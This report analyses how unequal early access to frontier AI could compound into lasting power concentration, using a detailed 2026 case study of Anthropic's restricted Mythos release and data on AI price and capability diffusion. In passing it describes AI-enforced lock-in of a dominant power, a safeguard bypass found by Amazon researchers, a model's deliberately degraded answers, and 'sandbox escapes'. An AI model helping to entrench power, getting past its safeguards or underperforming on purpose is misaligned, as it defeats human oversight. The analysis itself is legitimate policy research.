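# Unequal early access to transformative AI and the long-run concentration of power

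## What early access is and when an advantage compounds

Unequal early access to artificial intelligence (AI) means that some people, companies or countries can use the most capable AI systems before others can. It already exists on a modest scale. Developers use their own new models before outsiders do, and some models never reach the public, as the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration* (2025). The long-run value of such a head start is disputed. If some people or organisations get the strongest AI a year before everyone else, they may have no advantage left ten years later, because the others have long since bought the same or better systems at a lower price. Or they may still be ahead, because they used the year to acquire things that outlast the head start, such as customers, patents, political influence or the next generation of AI.

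### Transformative AI, early access and diffusion

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. His colleague Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most readers took it to mean something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

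*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, since nobody has specified what would make a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution. Transformative AI is also defined by its effects, so testing a model can't show in advance whether it qualifies. Evidence about early access therefore has to come from older technologies and from AI that may not meet the definition.

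Early access means using a technology before most others can, or using a better version or more of it than they can. A company that pays for the strongest version of an AI product therefore has early access even if a weaker version is free to all. The strongest version will usually be a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time. The developer may be further ahead, using an internal model it has not released.

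Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to others through sale, copying, leaks or independent invention. Software can spread very quickly. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. Google Research published a technique for imitating artistic styles but withheld the code for fear of misuse. Eleven days later one person had rebuilt it, and then released it to everyone. Meta limited the weights of its language model LLaMA (the trained parameters that in effect make up the model) to approved researchers, but within about a week they were on a public file-sharing network. Ordinary industrial secrets last somewhat longer. Using data from 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1985) found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and of the detailed workings of a new product or process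 within about a year. But a rival that knows how a product works may still be unable to make it. In AI, a follower may understand a method but lack the computing power to use it.

Two measures help describe how far a technology has diffused. The adoption lag is the time between its first use anywhere and its arrival in a given country or group. Intensity of use is how much of it that country or group uses after it arrives. Even when the lag is short, there can be a large and lasting difference in intensity. For example, a laboratory with one microscope and a laboratory with a thousand have both adopted the technology.

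### Unequal access to AI agents

Which version of AI people have and how much of it they can use may come to matter more than when they first get it, because the use of agents is growing. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with considerable autonomy, for instance by searching for suppliers, comparing their terms and placing an order. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) analyses unequal access to agents along the dimensions of availability, quality and quantity.

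Availability is whether someone can use even one agent. The structural requirements are that a company offers the agent in that person's country, the law permits it and the infrastructure to run it exists. Availability also depends on price, language, skill and ease of use. Sharp and colleagues distinguish access to a model from access to a working agent. A capable agent needs software around the model, and few providers build that software well.

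An agent's quality covers its core intelligence, speed, reliability, ability to use outside tools such as databases and payment systems, and disposition (behavioural tendencies such as how hard it bargains). One of these can improve without the others. Cheaper computing might give everyone an agent with strong reasoning, while the owners of important databases still decide whose agents get access. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, since an agent without tools can advise but not act.

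Quantity is the number of agents that someone can run. A user with many agents can try many approaches to a problem at once, and several middling agents can sometimes outperform a single better one. But near-identical agents tend to produce overlapping work, so the return on adding more may fall sharply, while a varied and well-coordinated group keeps benefiting from extra agents for longer. Results also depend on what the user brings, such as knowledge of the field and the ability to fit agents into existing work, so two firms with identical subscriptions can get very different value from them.

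The paper's boldest claim is that unequal access to AI agents differs in kind from earlier technological divides. A better tool makes its user more productive, but the user still does the work, whereas an agent does the work on the user's behalf. Someone who commands a thousand agents is like an employer with a large workforce. When two parties' agents negotiate, bid or plan against each other, the difference in their quality may directly decide the result, so quickly that people have little chance to step in.

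That claim seems half right. Rich people have always had delegates who compete directly with other people's delegates, as a wealthy litigant's lawyers do. Agents change what limits the practice. Lawyers are scarce, expensive and slow to train, while the number of agents is limited mainly by computing power. Sharp and colleagues say the same change could also help people who never had a lawyer. Cheap consumer agents could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and claim public benefits for people who now give up on the forms. The paper offers a framework and few measurements, and Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that much of what would drive this inequality, including automated negotiation, is new and largely unmeasured. We would need data to tell which of the two effects will be stronger.

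### Access, ownership and control

Using a technology, owning what it earns and deciding who else gets it are three different positions. Scholars of land and forests developed this distinction. Jesse Ribot and Nancy Peluso's *A Theory of Access* (2003), which Hansen, Myers and Chhotray summarise in *Access revisited*, defines access as "the ability to benefit from things". Property is narrower, a claim that the state or some other authority will enforce. A villager may benefit from a forest for decades without owning any of it. Control of access is the ability to mediate other people's access, and those who lack it typically have to give something up to keep their own. In Ribot and Peluso's example, workers keep access to the means of production by giving labour, and part of its proceeds, to the class that controls them.

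A business that rents a frontier model over the internet is in a similar position. It may get access early and may profit greatly from it, but it pays for every use, has limited say over updates, and can lose the service if the provider changes its terms. The provider also decides who can use which models. Open-weight models weaken that control because anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Users remain unequal, though, because they still need computing power and engineers, and richer users have more of both.

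Seger and colleagues make a similar distinction within AI policy. When companies promise to "democratise" AI, they may mean its use, its development, its profits or its governance, and progress on one can set back another. If the public votes to restrict a dangerous system, governance becomes more democratic but use becomes less so. Benefits can also be widely shared when access is very unequal. Seger and colleagues imagine a drug-discovery system that only a few designated people may operate, because others could use it to design poisons, while the medicines it yields go to everyone who needs them. Profits can also be shared without sharing access. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, an AI company would bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they exceeded a set share of world economic output, such as 1 percent.

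Owning and controlling AI seems to matter more in the long run than access alone. A firm that rents the best AI for a year keeps what it earned in that year, while its supplier earns money from every such firm and can choose which firms get early access next time.

### Power, decisive advantage and lock-in

In this report, power means the ability to make decisions that affect other people and to enforce them. 80,000 Hours warns of its most extreme concentration, a world in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. It distinguishes political power from the power to earn money and get things done. A company with an enormous workforce of AI agents would have plenty of economic and practical power, but courts, laws and elections might still deny it political power. Even a group that captured a government would be far from making all the important decisions,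 because no single institution does so today. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent.

A decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries should race to build human-level AI, identifies a flaw in the usual argument for expecting one. If levels of AI capability are numbered upward from 1, today's level, then AI at some high level N might well give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals still at level 1. It doesn't follow that the owner could dominate rivals at level N − 1, which are the ones it would face if others stayed close behind. So the size of the gap between the leader and its rivals matters as much as the level the leader has reached.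 That gap could widen quickly if each AI system helped to build a much better successor. But *Against racing to AGI* also points out that present-day security cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model, and that a country about to fall hopelessly behind might turn to sabotage or even missile strikes.

Most leads that matter fall far short of world domination. For example, a company or a social class can keep an outsized share of wealth for generations. Such an arrangement would become permanent through lock-in, a state in which a distribution of power or a set of values persists for a very long time because nothing remains that could change it.

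Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that defining lock-in as the impossibility of escape misses a central case, in which rulers are able to change society but never want to. Forethought prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in when great uncertainty about its long-run form gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. It accepts that this definition has the drawback of making lock-in a matter of degree. The two ideas can be reconciled for a distribution of power, which is locked in once nobody who is able to change it will do so.

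Nothing in history has lasted in quite this way, because rulers die, they cannot choose their successors' values exactly, new inventions upset their plans, and foreigners interfere. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove these obstacles. A dominant power could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, store copies in many places, and regularly reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that permanent loyalty is far easier to secure from AI supporters than from human ones. All of this assumes AI well beyond any in use and a power already strong enough to set up the scheme. Lock-in could therefore be the last stage of a growing lead, but it doesn't explain how the lead grew.

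### A simple model of a lead

An advantage compounds when it helps its holder gain further advantages, so that the holder's lead grows over time. A small illustrative model, not based on data, shows when this happens.

Let *L* be the size of a lead, in whatever unit suits the case: money, market share, months of technical progress. Each year the lead grows by a fraction *f*, because its holder reinvests what the lead brings in, and shrinks by a fraction *d*, because the technology diffuses to others. Starting from *L*₀, the lead after *n* years is

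*L*ₙ = *L*₀ × (1 + *f* − *d*)ⁿ

If *f* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, the lead is multiplied by 1.1 each year and is 2.6 times as large after ten years. If the values are swapped, the lead is multiplied by 0.9 each year and shrinks to 35% of its original size over the same period. The two outcomes differ more than sevenfold, although both rates are modest and neither case involves a dramatic event. If *f* and *d* are equal, the lead stays the same.

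The rates need not stay constant. Suppose reinvestment (*f*) exceeds diffusion (*d*) only while the early users have exclusive access, and then the two rates swap values. One year of growth followed by nine of decline leaves 0.43 of the original lead, while five years of growth followed by five of decline leaves 0.95. With these rates, even a long head start eventually fades unless its holder can keep *f* above *d* after the technology has spread.

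AI that speeds up AI research could raise *f* as the lead grows, producing superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises over time. A leader who controls access can also keep *d* low by refusing to sell. Rivals counteract this through imitation, hiring and theft.

*f* has to measure how much better the leader reinvests than everyone else does. If leaders and followers all turn gains into further gains at the same rate, the ratio of their wealth stays the same. Sociologists had long supposed that early success in science breeds later success and so widens inequality. Allison, Long and Krauze (1982) followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists and found that inequality in publication counts increased over time, but inequality in citations to all of a scientist's earlier work did not. They also showed that a mathematical model of cumulative advantage does not by itself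 imply growing inequality, but does if the rate of accumulation differs between people. For early AI users' advantage to compound, they must profit and reinvest faster than later users, who often buy a cheaper and better product and avoid the pioneers' mistakes.

### Four questions for each case

The model doesn't cover whether the followers are any worse off, and the numbers it holds fixed actually depend on prices, laws and people's choices. Comparing actual cases requires answering four questions.

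1. How long did the gap last? The answer should cover both the adoption lag and any difference in intensity of use that remained after the technology arrived.
2. Could early users turn their gain into the next gain? Money is easy to reinvest. Better health or a finished piece of work may be worth a great deal to the person who has it and still do little to produce another advantage.
3. Did the gain cost anyone else anything? A patient who recovers sooner takes nothing from other patients, whereas a negotiator who gets a better price takes it from the other side. The loss is built in for positional goods, whose value to the holder depends on how much of them others have.
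4. What closed the gap, if it closed? Prices may have fallen without anyone intending to help the latecomers, or a rival may have copied the technology, or a government may have forced the owner to share it. A gap that closed only because somebody fought to close it is weak evidence that the next one will close unaided.

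## The restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it had no plans to release to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix security flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outperform all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting such flaws. It found one that had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

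The restricted release of Mythos Preview is one of the best-documented cases of early access to AI. The dates and some of the recipients' names are public, and outsiders have counted some of the results. But Mythos Preview falls well short of transformative AI, and eight months is too short to show how an early lead develops in the long run.

### The case for letting defenders go first

Repairing a software flaw and attacking through it both start with finding it, so a model that finds flaws easily helps whoever gets it first. Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models before long, and it conceded in its May 2026 update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. A few months of exclusive access could let the owners of important software repair the worst flaws before attackers had the means to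 look for them. Anthropic deliberately created unequal access as a temporary measure for everyone's benefit.

The restricted release also had a national purpose. The April announcement argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology" and that governments should help maintain it.

The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a fantastic public-relations move. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic released too little data for anyone to check. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw endangers the software's users, and the industry usually waits 90 days before publishing. But withholding them meant that much of the early evidence came from Anthropic and its partners. The browser maker Mozilla,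 for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's previous best model. The increase is impressive, but Mozilla was examining a different version of the browser and may have searched harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute provides more independent support. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

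### Who was chosen

The announcement named twelve founding members: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, but Anthropic did not list them.

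On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on each organisation's code had to be potentially catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access too, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

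Neither criterion concerns wealth, and money played little part in the first months. A hedge fund could not get in simply by offering more. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to foundations that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Once the free use ran out, members would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they fed into the model and $125 for every million it produced.

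Access still correlated closely with wealth. Companies whose software reaches hundreds of millions of people tend to be very rich, and Apple, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google and Amazon are among the most valuable in the world. The main exceptions were non-profits such as the Linux Foundation. A regional hospital or a small bank would fail the test however badly it needed help, although it would benefit if its suppliers repaired their software. About 200 organisations had such tools by June, although Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need them.

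The choice of a bank is harder to justify on these grounds than the choice of a software company. Microsoft's customers get its repairs to Windows, but when a bank secures its own systems, most of the benefit stays with the bank and its customers, and rival banks get nothing. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named members, so at least one American bank had the model about two months before Anthropic announced its expansion abroad. The advantage also went beyond repairing code, as Mythos Preview helped one partner bank, which Anthropic did not name, stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

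### A public release, a recall and a return

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was at first available only to Glasswing members. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered Fable 5 users' questions about cybersecurity and most topics in biology and chemistry. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The public could therefore use nearly all of the new model's abilities, but not its cybersecurity ability, which was the reason Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. Both versions had the same prices, $10 and $50 per million tokens, which were less than half those of the preview.

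Public access lasted three days. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing member, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the method had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that weaker models had reproduced the findings, including Kimi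 K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic was defending its own product in making these claims, but it also says that government researchers tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The directive covered only the two newest models, and Anthropic said access to all its other models would continue. On those terms, Glasswing members could keep using the older Mythos Preview, which preserved their advantage over ordinary customers, who had nothing comparable from Anthropic. The directive was meant to keep a dangerous ability away from foreigners, but it took a much safer product away from the general public.

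The government then restored access in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a first set of organisations, all American and numbering about 100 according to Quartz (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and on 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again with a stricter filter. Quartz's article, published later in July, wrongly describes Fable 5 as still restricted. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, both domestic and foreign.

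When Fable 5 returned, how much people could use it depended on what they paid. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), subscribers could spend half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and Anthropic later extended this to full access until 12 July. Beyond that, they had to buy extra credits. The public's adoption lag was over by then, but differences in how much people used the model had begun to matter.

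### Government selection of recipients

The US government had also lost some access to Anthropic's models earlier in the year, partly by its own choice. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label stopped the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. By early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label and use the new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The same week, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the administration, which had wanted to leave AI companies alone, was starting to shape who could use their best systems.

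A presidential order of 2 June asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for government review before release. On 17 July the broadcaster CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would require companies to get Washington's approval before giving any partner a new model. The requirement would cover Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar group that OpenAI had set up for its own cybersecurity model. A White House official denied the report and said that companies alone decided when and to whom they released models. CNBC relied on one anonymous source according to Quartz, and two according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

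OpenAI's experience makes the denial hard to accept at face value. The administration had asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted partners, and OpenAI had agreed, which gave the government a say in who got access first, whatever the legal position. OpenAI released the models more widely in July. Anthropic had just lost its main selling point for nearly three weeks, so any company could see what might happen if it refused.

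The government also secured early access for itself. To settle the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners models with important national-security abilities before any broad release, so that they could test the models and their safeguards. Testing is a sensible reason for early access, but that access also gives the state a head start over every other user.

Many people objected to how Washington made its choices. Critics accused the administration of overreach, and DW, the German broadcaster, reported that it had not explained how it would vet organisations or on what grounds they would get Mythos. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also expressed concern about the government picking who gets the top models. In August the White House and the largest developers reviewed a framework for evaluating models, which the White House declined to publish. Smaller AI companies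 were unhappy, and critics quoted by Nolan (2026) warned that Washington might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race".

Anthropic's criteria were rough, but a rejected organisation could read them and argue that it met them, which it could not do with the government's. Foreign governments also worried that a decision in Washington could cut off their companies overnight. *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that they will respond by building their own frontier models or turning to less restrictive suppliers. If they do, the restrictions would help to shorten the lead they were meant to preserve.

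### What the recipients found, and who benefited

In the first month or so, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them serious. In October, Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). Its own scans of open-source software had added another 5,500 by October. People had so far rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as serious. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because only some of its partners had answered its survey.

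Finding a flaw protects nobody until it is repaired. The evidence on repairs to the partners' own software is encouraging but incomplete. Palo Alto Networks issued a release with more than five times the usual number of repairs, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anyone who installs these updates benefits, including people who have never heard of Mythos. But Anthropic has not published an overall count of how many of the 129,000 flaws the software's owners have fixed.

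Repairs to open-source software are much better documented, and the results are poor. On 22 May Anthropic's official dashboard showed that it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had repaired 97, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic said that it was early days and that it expected many more repairs soon, but few followed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, reports that by 2 November Anthropic's public register listed 37,966 findings and only 217 repairs (0.6%), just 15 of them new since September.

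The 0.6% figure somewhat overstates the failure. Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that no human has yet confirmed, and the register misses some repairs. In September, VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs while the register listed 202. Garrity has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. Even if the official figure were doubled, only a little over 1% of the findings would have led to a repair.

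Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of those 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. This is weak evidence, because the programme was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before anyone else knew of them, and attackers would rarely use flaws repaired that early.

There were too few people to deal with the reported flaws. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws in October and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Some volunteers had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down. Others asked for everything at once, and Anthropic sent them nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not security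 flaws and six were minor.

Companies with paid engineers fared much better, even with a weaker model. Anthropic's customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to these firms fixing their own code. The benefits of early access therefore depended heavily on the resources recipients already had. A list of flaws was mostly extra work for an overworked volunteer, but a rich company could use it to make its software safer within weeks.

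Nobody outside the programme lost anything when Mozilla repaired Firefox. Making one organisation more secure usually doesn't make others less secure, although attackers may turn to easier targets once the best-defended ones become too hard to attack. Outsiders complain that they had to wait for protection, and most of those in open-source software are still waiting.

### How long the lead lasted

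How long Mythos's lead lasted depends on which ability one measures and who has to catch up. Schneier saw no lead to begin with. By 5 May, four weeks after the announcement, Axios judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities, and by June GPT-5.5 was widely available. On 22 May, however, Anthropic cited two new academic tests in which Mythos Preview still ranked first at exploiting flaws. Anthropic had supported the development of both tests, but they are more specific evidence than a line in a news story. GPT-5.5 may have caught up in finding flaws while remaining behind in exploiting them.

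Glasswing members' lead over the public in general AI ability lasted nine to twelve weeks. The public first caught up on 9 June, when Fable 5 came out, and caught up for good on 1 July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, about 14 weeks after the April announcement. The model came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one independent test, according to Quartz.

Open-weight models matter most for the argument about defenders, because nobody can recall them or cut off users' access. They generally trail the best closed models by some months. It is unclear whether or when one matched Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, because a model can do well on general tests and still be much worse at finding and exploiting software flaws.

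The members' lead over the public in general ability lasted an estimated two to three months. In cybersecurity, it may have lasted only a month if Axios was right about GPT-5.5, but if the two academic tests are more reliable, it had not ended by late May. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, though by Axios's account OpenAI already had one. Even a few weeks gave companies with paid engineers enough time to repair many of the flaws in their own software, while open-source projects had recorded only 217 repairs after almost seven months.

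These figures measure how long others took to reach the level of April's model. A place on the list was worth more than early access to any one model, because members could move on to newer ones. They could upgrade to Mythos 5 in June, and Mythos 5.1 was available to approved users by October. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was better still at finding flaws.

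Since 6 October other security professionals have been able to apply for a place. Anthropic now offers three levels of access, depending on the work an applicant does, and has moved existing Glasswing members to the level with the fewest safeguards. In a test of 50 cybersecurity tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked every task for a user without approval and 46 for a user approved for defensive work. They blocked none for a user approved to carry out authorised test attacks, and the model completed 34 of that user's tasks. Since all three users had the same model, the remaining gap is in what they are permitted to do with it, and competition from other companies will close that gap only if those companies are less strict.

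### Gains that could outlast the lead

Safer software helps a company gain further advantages only modestly. Having fewer break-ins saves the company money and keeps its customers' trust, but does not make it better at acquiring the next model. Productivity gains are easier to reinvest. The payments company Stripe tested Fable 5 before its release and reported that in one day the model made a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Stripe's competitors could do the same once Fable 5 was public, so the head start was worth a few weeks of such savings.

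Anthropic had the longest head start and the fewest restrictions. Its scientists used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and found strong candidates for 9 of the 14 proteins they targeted. When it announced this in June, Fable 5 was passing most biology questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic planned to admit only a small number of outside researchers to a version without that restriction. It had reason to be cautious, because the same skills could help someone design a dangerous virus. But the restriction also meant that the company could pursue discoveries its customers could not yet attempt with the same model. Most drug candidates fail, and Anthropic has not said what it will do with these. If one succeeds, a patent could protect it for many years after Mythos 5 is obsolete.

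Fable 5's safeguards also directly protected Anthropic's lead. If users seemed to be copying Fable 5's abilities into a model of their own, the safeguards switched them to the weaker model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse answers about how to build powerful AI. Anthropic says it introduced the measures against copying to stop developers in authoritarian countries from releasing similar systems without safeguards, but they also slow down its competitors. In the simple model of a lead, they lower *d*, the rate at which the technology spreads to others, and this benefits the organisation best placed to use its AI to build the next one.

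## How fast frontier AI becomes cheap and widely available

In 2026 the public waited nine to twelve weeks for the general abilities that members of Project Glasswing already had. How much such a wait matters depends on how fast existing abilities get cheaper and how fast the leading developers reach new ones. An ability found only in the best model becomes cheap within a year or two, but by then that model's developer usually has a better one.

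### The access effect and the performance effect

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) defines compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets from each dollar spent on training compute. Efficiency rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. According to estimates cited in the paper, the graphics chips used in machine learning doubled the computing they did per dollar about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every nine months. Together these rates would multiply efficiency by about 3.6 a year. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

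Rising efficiency makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Rising efficiency also means that a given budget buys a better model. This performance effect helps the richest developers as well as the poorest.

An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose efficiency quadruples every year, and a model gains one level of performance each time its effective compute (spending times efficiency) quadruples. Three developers each train one model a year, always on the same budget.

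| Year | Cost of reaching level 4 | Large developer ($256 million a year) | Medium developer ($16 million a year) | Small developer ($1 million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $256 million | Level 4 | Level 2 | Level 0 |
| 2 | $16 million | Level 6 | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| 4 | $1 million | Level 8 | Level 6 | Level 4 |

In year 0, only the large developer can reach level 4. By year 4, all three developers have reached it, and the cost of doing so has fallen 256-fold. But the large developer is then at level 8, still four levels ahead of the small one.

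Constant budgets are a generous assumption, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. If the large developer in the example quadrupled its budget every year, it would gain two levels a year instead of one. By year 4 it would be at level 12, eight levels ahead of the small developer. The small developer's delay in reaching a given level would also grow, from four years for level 4 to six years for level 8. Budgets cannot grow this fast for long, since by year 4 the leader would be spending $65 billion on a single model.

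The example is also too pessimistic because it assumes, like the paper's basic model, that developers can use only what they train themselves. Most people and companies instead rent a frontier model or download an open-weight model that someone else trained, which cuts the delay from years to months.

The value of a constant lead also varies with the task. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. Where performance has a ceiling like this, followers catch up and the leader's extra spending is wasted. But in contests such as share trading or lawsuits, the side with a slightly better model can win most of the gains. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may keep its customers even after losing its technical lead, for instance by building its model into products that people already use and would find hard to leave.

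### The falling price of a given ability

The cost of running a model matters more to users than the cost of training it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score, at different dates, on five standard tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell. In January 2025, an OpenAI model that scored 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question to run. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

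Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, dropping 66% in a quarter. Two years later they are falling 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge early users a premium, before competition and better technology bring the price down.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a far slower decline. It used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, adjusted for quality as estimated from benchmark scores. On this measure, prices roughly halved each year. The posted price of the same model, tracked from month to month, fell by only about 10% a year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models use many more tokens to work through a problem before answering.

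The two studies probably differ so much because they follow different buyers. Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who switches at once to the cheapest model that reaches the required score. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including expensive models that a careful shopper would avoid. Both studies depend on benchmarks, which are an imperfect guide to real work. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of decline changed by two-thirds. A large fall in the price of answering exam-style questions therefore seems well established, but the fall in the price of finished work is much less certain.

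The list prices of the newest models fall less than either study's headline figure suggests. Woolf (2026) compiled the announcements of summer 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. OpenAI introduced Luna in June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% five weeks later. Its stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $5 and $30, the same as the model it replaced. Users who want the latest capabilities still pay about as much as before, even though last year's capabilities have become very cheap.

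### How far open-weight models lag behind

Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, the closed model's developer can no longer decide who has that level of ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long this takes. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a fixed index to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, but was by then 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

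On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Raschka's figures also show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Like the small developer in the example, open-weight models have improved enormously over this time without getting clearly closer to the frontier.

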